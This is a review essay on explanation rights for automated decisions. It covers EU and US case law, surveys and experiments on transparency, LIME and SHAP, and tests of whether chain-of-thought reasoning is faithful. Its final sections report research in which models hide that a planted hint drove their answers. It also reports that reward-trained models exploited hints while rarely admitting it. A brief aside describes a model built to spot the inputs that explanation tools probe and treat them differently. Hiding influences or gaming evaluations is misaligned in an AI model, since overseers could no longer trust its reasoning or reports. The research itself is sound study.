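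In October 2019 a federal court found that D&B had broken the GDPR by failing to provide the information, or at least to justify withholding it. CK then asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The council refused because it thought D&B had told her enough, although the company had disclosed nothing more since the judgment. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what D&B should hand over.

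That court appointed an expert, who said D&B should disclose the data it had used about CK, such as her date of birth, address and sex. The expert said it should also give her the mathematical formula, the value it assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value (an age band, for example). To let her check this information, D&B should add other people's results from the six months before and after her own. Richard de la Tour (2024) reports in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as Advocate General (an independent court adviser), that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases that were not anonymised.

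The Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU. It asked what information is "meaningful", and whether CK must receive enough to contest the decision and to check whether D&B's account was true. It also asked what should happen when that information would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, and whether Austria could exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

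The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. D&B must give it in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The court called this a "genuine right to an explanation" that covers both how the mechanism works and its result. It therefore rejected the view of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi on the point that had divided scholars since 2017.

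The court first compared the wording of the GDPR in different languages. The Dutch version requires useful information, the Romanian relevant information and the Spanish significant information, while the English "meaningful" can refer to either intelligibility or value. The court decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation has to be both relevant and understandable. It then considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that a person can't effectively give her view of a decision, or contest it, without understanding the reasons for it. Recital 71 supported this reading, though it could not have created the right on its own.

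The CJEU ruled that D&B cannot comply just by sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula might contain everything an expert needs to recalculate the score, but someone who can't read it couldn't tell that, say, her address counted heavily against her. A complete list of steps might include that fact in plain words, but she could easily miss it in such a long document.

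The Vienna court's expert had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that only the formula and an account of its values would let CK understand her profile and challenge it. The expert was asking what someone would need to check the score, while the CJEU was asking what CK could follow. Both questions are sensible, since a short explanation in plain language is easier to use than the formula but harder to check.

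Richard de la Tour agreed that D&B didn't have to disclose its algorithm, but he wanted the explanation to describe the criteria and their weights. He also wanted it to be complete enough for CK to verify an objective link between the method and the result. The court adopted much of his opinion but did not repeat either requirement in its answer.

| | The expert | The Advocate General | The CJEU |
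|---|---|---|---|
| CK's own data | Required | Required | Required |
| Formula | Required | Not required | Not enough by itself |
| Weights of the factors | Required | Required | Not specified |
| Other people's results | At least 25 cases, not anonymised | Anonymised examples could help | Not specified |
| Enough detail for CK to verify the explanation | Required | Required | Not specified |

The court did not say whether an explanation must cover weights, so the point is arguable. The English version of the judgment says that CK must be able to understand which of her data D&B used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but its version fits the rest of the judgment better. A list of inputs would hardly explain the "principles" of a calculation, and D&B had already told CK that it weighted some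 data equally, which had not made the refusal any clearer.

The CJEU also held that complexity does not relieve a company of the duty to explain, so D&B can't refuse because its system is too complicated. A company whose model nobody can interpret must still find a way to explain its results, or it risks breaking the law each time someone asks for an explanation.

### Showing how different data would have changed the result

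The court suggested that the Vienna court could, for example, find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed.

The suggestion could mean reporting the smallest change that would have got CK the contract, or describing how much her score moves as each fact about her changes. The court did not say which it meant, or how many variations a company should report. Like the lender with the three-factor formula, D&B would still have to choose which changes to mention.

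Which change D&B reports affects what CK can do. If D&B told her that she would have passed with a higher income, she would learn what to improve. If it told her that she would have passed at a different address, she probably couldn't act on that, but she would have a good reason to contest the decision. The court tied the right to an explanation to the ability to contest decisions, so a company that reports only the changes a customer could easily make arguably doesn't give them what the ruling requires.

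An explanation of this kind must also describe the process that produced the refusal. The words "actually applied" matter because of the contradiction in CK's case. The CJEU said she could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile the operator had relied on. If that profile differed from the result D&B had sent her, D&B would have to explain the difference. The GDPR thus requires a true explanation, but CK would probably need a regulator or court to find out whether she had received one. Researchers can test generated explanations against a model's behaviour, but none of the judges in these cases did so.

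### What happens to trade secrets

D&B had argued that it could keep its method secret, and Austrian law supported it. Under the country's data protection act, people generally had no right of access if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because a member state can't decide the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy in advance.

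A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides whether the company must disclose all, part or none of it. Under the GDPR, these considerations should not be a reason to withhold all information.

Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts, since a company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. But secrecy could still make it harder to verify an explanation. The Vienna court had recognized that if only a judge saw the evidence, CK would have to contest a decision without the details that might show it was wrong. The judge would also have to understand those details, and in this case the court had needed an expert just to list what to ask for.

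The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves national courts to decide the dispute, so its judgment did not itself give CK an explanation. The judgment came more than five years after she had won in Austria. A case like this shows what judges will accept once someone has pursued a company that far, but not how often companies explain their decisions, because most people who lose a €10 phone contract presumably don't go to court, and a company that explains its decisions well is unlikely to be sued.

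### A limit on requests

In March 2026 the CJEU ruled in *Brillen Rottler* on when a company can refuse an access request altogether. An Austrian resident had signed up for a German optician's newsletter and asked for access to his data 13 days later, according to Mondaq. According to Reed Smith's *Access denied*, the court confirmed that a company can refuse even a person's first request if the request is abusive, but the ruling also left companies more exposed to compensation claims.

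The case matters here because people request explanations of automated decisions under the same article, although the case itself did not concern one. The ruling is unlikely to stop someone like CK, who lost a contract and has an obvious reason to ask why. It could be more of an obstacle to campaigners who apply to many companies to compare their answers.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

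American courts have mostly approached the question through the constitutional right to due process, which requires public bodies to use fair procedures before they take away someone's liberty or property.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a judge to consider a risk score when sentencing, even though the developer of the scoring program refused to disclose how it weighted the factors. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The scores put him at high risk, and the judge mentioned them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

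Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score without knowing how the program calculated it. The court replied that he could check the inputs, which came from his own answers and public records of his criminal history. It also relied on the trial judge's statement that other factors supported the sentence and that he would have imposed it without the score.

The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain which other factors support the sentence. The court also required reports containing the scores to warn that the developer had kept the weights secret, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk.

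These warnings describe the system as a whole, so the court in effect accepted some disclosure about the system's design in place of an explanation of the decision. They give a judge reason to be cautious but don't show whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

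### Teachers who could not check their scores

A federal judge in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated teachers with software from SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress on tests. The district wanted to be able to dismiss teachers with low ratings. SAS kept its software secret, and the district didn't verify the scores.

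The teachers could not recalculate their scores from the information they received. The judge noted that anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong. Correcting one score was also difficult because each depended on a comparison with other teachers, so a correction could change their scores too. He concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and let their due process claim go to trial.

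He did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if a public employer's policy of relying on secret scores was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to drop the policy and keep the trade secret protected. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently test or challenge.

The two cases differ in how much depended on the score. The Wisconsin court described the COMPAS score as one factor among several, while the Houston district proposed to dismiss teachers over theirs. The SCHUFA judgment depended on a similar question. But it would be odd if a teacher had a stronger claim to check a score than a man facing six years in prison. A judge can also easily say that a score was one factor among several, which a defendant would find hard to disprove.

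The rulings also carry different legal weight. *Loomis* is a final decision of Wisconsin's highest court, but it binds only that state's courts. The Houston judge ruled before trial that the claim could proceed and dismissed the teachers' other constitutional claims. The case then settled, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning. Due process claims work only against public bodies, so neither case would help someone refused a loan by a private bank.

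### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

American borrowers have a separate right to reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

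This duty is wider than the GDPR's because it applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a borrower doesn't have to prove that the bank relied heavily on a score. But the duty requires less detail about each reason, since naming the factor can be enough.

The federal regulator, the CFPB, issued two circulars on how this applies to AI. In 2022 it said that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its algorithm is too complex to yield specific reasons, much as the CJEU later held in CK's case. In 2023 it added that lenders can't pick the nearest reason on the sample form if that reason is inaccurate or too vague. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

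A circular only sets out the bureau's reading of the law, and the bureau can withdraw one without changing the law. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons whether or not either circular remains in force. Without firm guidance, though, lenders have more freedom to decide how specific a reason has to be.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

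Article 86 of the EU's AI Act explicitly gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It covers decisions that a deployer, such as a bank, bases on the output of a high-risk system in most of the areas the act lists, including credit scoring and recruitment. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

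The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that are not fully automated. If a bank has an employee approve every refusal, and the employee really exercises judgment, the bank could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR but would still owe an explanation under Article 86. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mainly fills gaps that the GDPR leaves.

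The bank must give the explanation even if another company built the system. This raises the same difficulty as in SCHUFA, where the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The provider's instructions under Article 13 may not contain enough information for the bank to explain an output, so the bank may have to negotiate for that information in its contract with the provider.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the Digital Omnibus postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules for classifying listed uses such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, so a refused applicant will probably be able to use the right in practice from that date. To rely on it sooner, an applicant would have to persuade a court that Article 86 works without the postponed rules.

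A Bulgarian court has already asked the CJEU what Article 86 means. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025) describes a telecoms company's claim against a customer who hadn't paid his bills and objected to its automatic calculation of fees. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether the customer can learn which algorithm produced his invoices and whether a judge can demand the source code.

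The case is a poor test of Article 86 because the court sent its questions in November 2024, long before the right could apply, and phone billing isn't among the act's high-risk uses. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, concluded in May that neither this reference nor another from the same court could succeed under Article 86 yet. The CJEU rejected a further request in the billing dispute as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had not supplied enough information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

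The other reference concerns a dispute between two insurers. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and describes an expert witness who prepared his report with software that he did not write and can't fully explain. Here the judge needs the explanation, because she has to decide how far to trust the report. Article 86 gives rights to people affected by a deployer's decision but doesn't mention judges who have to rely on an AI system's output as evidence.

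## Studies of what people want to know and how they use it

The CJEU decided what would be intelligible to CK by interpreting the GDPR, not by looking at evidence of what customers understand. Researchers have gathered such evidence by asking people what they want to know about AI systems and by testing in experiments how they use the information.

### Similar wishes, unequal access

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The participants were 250 users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 policymakers. Participants rated the importance of 13 features, such as sources, confidence indicators, training data information and independent audits, and said whether an AI tool they used provided each one.

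| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of the features (0–100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average share who said their tool provided a feature | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Said current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Knew of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The groups cared equally about transparency, but users found much less of it. This is partly because most users have never heard of system cards, which companies publish to report a system's tests, risks and limits. Users who say that a tool has no documentation may be mistaken, but they still lack the information in it.

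Smith and colleagues subtract availability from importance and call the result a gap. They acknowledge that this combines two different kinds of measure. For example, if everyone rates a feature 4 out of 5, its importance is 75 on the 0–100 scale. If 75% of people have that feature, the gap is zero, even though a quarter of them lack something they consider important. The availability figures also leave out people who didn't know whether they had a feature, and 121 of the 400 didn't know whether anyone had audited their tool. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the size of any one gap.

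The groups did differ on some details. Users rated sources higher than the other groups did, while policymakers gave more weight to training data and audits. About a third of policymakers prioritized knowing whether AI had produced something, compared with 13–15% of users and builders. Whether AI produced something is the main thing Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell the public.

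People's priorities also depended on what they were doing. For a low-stakes question, 12% of users put limits on a tool's proper use among their top three features, but 44% did for a health question. Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard can serve everyone, but their results support a weaker conclusion. All three groups most often chose sources, explanations and confidence indicators for the low-stakes question, so a standard could require those everywhere and add to them for particular uses. It could also set separate requirements for each audience, as IEEE 7001 does.

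### One document for several readers

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task and exchange messages. One interviewee wanted to know what information an agent had at all times, because errors could enter there. Others said that users mainly need to know what a system can't do, or that auditors need to trace how it used data. Naik and colleagues point out that the detail developers want could overwhelm users, while a summary for users could leave out what auditors need.

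Suppose the lender replaces its formula with three agents. One reads payslips, another checks debts, and the third decides. If the first agent misreads an applicant's income, an engineer can find the mistake in the log of the agents' messages. The applicant would probably miss it in a fifty-page log, but would notice it at once in a letter stating the income the lender used. An auditor who wanted to know how often such mistakes happened would need the logs of thousands of applications.

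The lender can avoid much of this conflict by writing a separate document for each reader, though someone still has to decide what the short version leaves out.

Timing causes another conflict. One interviewee said companies need transparency before they can rely on a system in the long run, but at first they mostly want proof that it works. If they ask for records only later, the developer may not have kept them. The interviews can't show how common this is, since all 13 interviewees worked for one company and were partly guessing what users and auditors want.

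Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, consider AI systems in public services, such as cameras that read number plates and issue parking fines. Their paper is conceptual and has no participants. They call transparency meaningful only if it connects to people's lives and enables them to act. Publishing the cameras' error rate would help an auditor, but a wrongly fined driver needs the photograph and a way to appeal. Under this definition, the same document could be meaningfully transparent in a city with a working appeals process but not in a city without one.

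### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Surveys show what people ask for, but not whether it helps them. Experiments can test that, though "it helps" can mean several things. If the lender showed its staff how its model works, it could measure at least five outcomes:

| Outcome | How the lender could measure it |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Ask staff how well they understand the model |
| Trust | Ask staff how far they would rely on it |
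| Ability to predict the model | Show staff a new applicant and ask what score the model will give |
| Error detection | Include cases that the model gets badly wrong and see whether staff correct them |
| Decision quality | Compare the staff's decisions with who later repaid |

The first two depend on what people say about themselves, and staff could score highly on both while approving the wrong loans.

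### A grade explained in three ways

A well-known experiment on trust is Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). It involved 103 students on an online course who graded each other's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to allow for harsh or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned the students to three groups:

- 39 students saw only their final grade;
- 34 also read that a statistical procedure had adjusted it for bias and accuracy;
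- 30 saw all this plus the original grades from their peers and how the procedure had changed them.

The students then answered questions that produced a trust score from 0 to 6.

| | Grade only | With the procedure | With the procedure and original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade lower than expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade about as expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

Among students given the least or the most information, those who were disappointed trusted the system about one standard deviation less than the others. Among students given the middle amount, there was no difference in trust. Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency.

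This is weak evidence for a general rule. The table divides 103 students into six groups averaging only 17 each. The difference in the middle column disappeared partly because disappointed students reported more trust and partly because the others reported less. Across all the students, the amount of information had no significant effect.

The third message also contained a different kind of information, the students' original grades. These showed students how much their peers disagreed, so losing some trust may have been reasonable. The trust score included a question about how well students felt they understood the grading, so it combined two of the five outcomes.

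### A flat with three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments that measured what people did as well as what they said. The 3,800 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of New York flats. One group had no help, and the other four saw predictions from a simple formula. The formula used either two facts about each flat (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. The two-fact and eight-fact formulas gave the same predictions for almost every flat, so these four groups differed mainly in how much they could see.

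People who saw the two-factor formula were much better at predicting its output than the other groups. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-factor formula with its weights hidden. On ordinary flats the formula's estimates were better than theirs, so following it more closely would have made them more accurate.

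The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula's prediction was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in this experiment and 0.3 in a repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices.

This is surprising because the fault is visible in the weights, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used to work out which flats the formula would get wrong. They suggest that the extra numbers distracted participants from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the layout was unusual, and visible weights no longer made a significant difference for that group. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since those participants also learned from the message exactly what to look at. In the third experiment,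 participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the formula, and visible weights did no detectable harm.

The same weights therefore helped researchers who were looking for faults and hindered people who were pricing one flat after another.

### Language models that argue for their answers

A price formula can't defend itself, but a language model can write a fluent paragraph in support of a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both or neither. The percentages of correct final answers were:

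| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67 | 78 | 73 | 80 |
| Theta was wrong | 22 | 17 | 32 | 23 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident in their final answers, even when those were wrong answers taken from Theta. Sources made people agree more often with Theta's right answers and less often with its wrong ones.

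Explanations can still improve decisions overall. In these results, an explanation raises the share of correct answers by 11 percentage points when the system is right and lowers it by about 5 when the system is wrong, so it helps on average if the system is right more than about 30% of the time. Sources alone produce more correct answers than an explanation alone unless the system is right more than about 75% of the time. These thresholds assume that people would react in the same way to a more accurate system and that all mistakes are equally serious. Even when an explanation improves decisions on average, it can make errors harder to catch, and in medicine the improvement would not justify that.

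Theta's explanations gave reasons to believe an answer but did not describe how the system had reached it. Language models can also write out step-by-step reasoning, which may not be true. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice flaws in such reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about a moral situation, and inserted an error into some of the reasoning. Readers reported an error in 69% of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% when it included invented details, but only 39% when it left out an important step. When the reasoning was sound, 16% reported an error. Omissions matter for disclosure generally, because an applicant who reads an incomplete letter has to notice what is missing.

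Confident wording reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40%, but left trust almost unchanged. Trust was closely tied to whether readers agreed with the verdict. Readers still trusted sound reasoning more than reasoning with invented details, with average ratings of 3.2 and 2.2 out of 7.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 306 people judged loan applicants, first without help and then with the chance to change their decision after seeing an AI's advice. Some explored feature attributions, counterfactuals and other explanations on a dashboard, while others asked for them in a chat. The chat brought limited gains in understanding and trust, but both groups relied on the AI too much, and a chat powered by a language model made this worse. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which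 people think they understand a system better than they do. A lender's staff might therefore feel better informed and still approve the wrong people.

In other recent experiments, explanations mostly did little to improve people's decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction and then an explanation of it. After they saw the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 34% when the prediction was wrong and went from 65% to 62% when it was right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people given a neutral explanation and lower among those given persuasive ones.

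*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) is a partial exception. Explanations about fairness left participants' overall accuracy on parole decisions at about 60%, but their decisions to deny parole were more often correct, and their accuracy differed less between races and between sexes. Measuring only average accuracy would have missed these benefits.

### What the combined studies show

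In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025), Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust. The correlation doesn't show whether people trusted the right systems.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared the decisions of people working with AI against those of the people or the AI alone, whichever were better. When people received explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they received both, it did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

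A plausible reason is that people need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations accompany good advice. Loan officers rarely get such feedback quickly, since a borrower may take years to default, and they never find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Just 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none randomly varied whether participants received it, so the comparison shows only a correlation.

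The older findings have held up fairly well. Explanations can help people predict what a model will do, and often make them more willing to agree with it, but neither effect reliably helps them notice when the model is wrong. According to newer studies, sources, visible contradictions and perhaps feedback can help, because they give people something to check an answer against.

### Warnings and confidence displays

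Smith and colleagues surveyed users and found that confidence indicators had the largest gap between importance and availability. Experiments suggest that disclosing when a system is unsure often just makes people more cautious in general, although it should help them rely on the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images. The researchers tested a permanent warning, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve *appropriate* reliance, which also requires accepting good advice. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

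In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty about the whole output reduced people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale, while marking it on individual words had no significant effect. The displays didn't significantly widen the gap between people's confidence when the AI was right and when it was wrong. But people do pay attention to such information. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, while the type of explanation made no difference.

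A warning that appears under every answer carries even less information, because it looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing such warnings or take them as a sign that the system is trustworthy.

### More information or better presentation

If a transparency standard gave one point for each fact users can see about a model, the eight-factor formula with visible weights would have scored highest in the flat experiments. But in the first two experiments, people who saw this version were worse at predicting the model's output than the other groups with a model, so a standard that measured users' understanding would have ranked it last. Their own price estimates were also worse.

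A defender of disclosure can reply that the problem is poor presentation, since the eight weights don't have to be on the screen where people make decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the details until a user asks for them and warning the user when a case is unusual.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the best recent support for this reply. Participants had to tell whether a text was written by AI. They were right 50% of the time with the text alone and 51–55% with five ordinary kinds of explanation. Accuracy rose to 64% with explanations from a model trained using data on human decisions. The method needs cases with known answers, and it selects explanations for their effect on readers, so they may not describe the system truthfully.

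The reply is a good defence of disclosure. An auditor can use a full list of weights that would confuse a customer, so the customer's confusion is no reason to withhold the list from the auditor. But the reply also implies that counting the facts a company discloses doesn't measure how well anyone understands them. To measure that, the lender would have to test its letters on applicants, for example by asking them which change would get them the loan and checking their answers against the formula.

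### Paid volunteers and short tasks

Most of the experiments used members of the public who had nothing at stake. Kim and colleagues paid participants $3.75 for a task that typically took 15 minutes, and chose questions that most people get wrong. Kizilcec studied students with real grades at stake, but had far fewer participants. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback. A loan officer who uses one system for years might learn its weaknesses, or might stop checking it.

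In some experiments, researchers may also blame people for mistakes they couldn't have avoided. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers can judge people's decisions only against a clearly defined best decision. If a participant doesn't know the answer or how often the AI is right, following its advice may be sensible even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

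None of these experiments tested regulators, auditors or accident investigators, who may spend months on one system and can ask for more information. The members of the public who overlooked a third bathroom spent only a few minutes on the task, so we can infer little from their mistake about what an investigator would find in the same formula.

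## Tests of whether a model's explanations are true

An investigator can check the lender's formula by redoing the calculation. If the lender switched to a model that nobody could interpret, she would have to rely on a program's explanation, which might be false even if it was clear and detailed. A *faithful* explanation names the factors that produced the output, not merely plausible ones.

Researchers usually don't know a model's real reasons, so they can't compare an explanation with them. Most tests therefore change something about a case, run the model again, and check whether the result fits the explanation.

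### How LIME and SHAP divide up a decision

The feature attribution tools LIME and SHAP can give different answers about the same decision, as a small example shows.

Suppose the lender's new model starts everyone at 150 points and approves anyone who keeps at least 100. It takes off 60 points if an applicant has both a low income and high debt, but nothing if he has only one of the two. It takes off 40 points if he has been in his job for only a short time. An applicant with all three problems scores 50, so the lender refuses him. The lender can't see these rules because they are encoded in the model's parameters.

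LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case:

1. It makes many copies of the application and changes some of the facts in each.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original.
4. It finds the weighted sum of the facts that best matches the model's scores, and reports the weights.

SHAP applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. It starts from a baseline, here an applicant with none of the three problems, and swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time. It attributes to each fact the change in score when that fact goes in. Low income doesn't change the score if it goes in before high debt, but lowers it by 60 points if it goes in afterwards, so SHAP averages the changes over every possible order. Income goes in before debt in three of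 the six orders, so SHAP attributes an average loss of 30 points each to income and debt.

| | Low income | High debt | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, if copies with one change dominate | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 40 |

According to SHAP, the main reason for the refusal is the applicant's short time in the job. But if he had been there longer, he would have scored only 90 and the lender would still have refused him. A higher income or less debt would have raised his score to 110.

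Both results are correct. With this setting, LIME estimates the effect of each change by itself, while SHAP divides the 100-point difference between the applicant and the baseline among the three facts. If LIME gave equal weight to all eight combinations of the facts, it would produce the same figures as SHAP. The main reason in the applicant's letter could therefore depend on how LIME weights the combinations, a setting he doesn't know about.

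Both tools also have to estimate when used on real models. Twenty inputs can be arranged in more than two billion billion orders, so SHAP programs have to use samples or shortcuts. LIME usually picks its copies at random, so two runs on the same application can give different explanations. Both tools may create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in one job, and the model's output for such a person reveals little about how it treats real ones. A dishonest lender could build a model that recognises these artificial cases and treats them more fairly than it treats real customers.

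### When the tools disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) named this difficulty. It reported interviews with data scientists, 84% of whom had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. It also measured how often the tools disagreed and called for ways to tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

When developers train a neural network only for accuracy, explanation tools often disagree about which inputs mattered to its output. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between the tools one of the aims of training, so that developers could control how much disagreement remained.

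This could give applicants more consistent letters, but agreement isn't evidence that the explanations are true, because two tools that rely on similar artificial cases can agree on the same wrong answer. LIME and SHAP would also agree about the lender's model if it took off separate points for income and debt. Training the model to do so would change its decisions to make them easier to explain, which may be worthwhile if the model stays accurate.

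An investigator can test an attribution more directly by changing the factor it names and running the model again. In the example, LIME's first set of figures would do better on this test, because they estimate the effect of a single change. SHAP's figures would do badly, although they are correct answers to a different question. The investigator has to decide what the explanation should tell her before she can test whether it is true.

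### Planting a hint

Language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A model generates this passage in the same way as any other text. Nothing in that process guarantees that the written steps determined the answer, even though they look like a record of how the model reached it.

Researchers often test this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such a test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download:

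1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but answers C when a hint is added. In its reasoning, it gives only chemical reasons for C. Since the hint is the only thing that changed, the reasoning probably leaves out something that affected the answer.

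Young used 498 questions and several kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs with a written hint. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Two models, each with 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

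Anthropic's paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had found much lower rates with the same kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The paper also reports that models trained to exploit hints for a reward learned to use them, but mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double Anthropic's figure for the same model. The likely causes are more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly updates to the model, so the difference doesn't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026.

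How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the type of hint. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Testing only one type would have suggested that the model almost always or almost never acknowledges hints.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Whoever runs the test also has to decide what counts as admitting that the hint was used. The reasoning might include the professor's opinion and a plan to check it, followed by an argument for C on other grounds. This mentions the hint, but a reader would think the model had reached C independently.

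*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in 74.4% of them. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the cases the search had missed. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer in 69.7% of cases.

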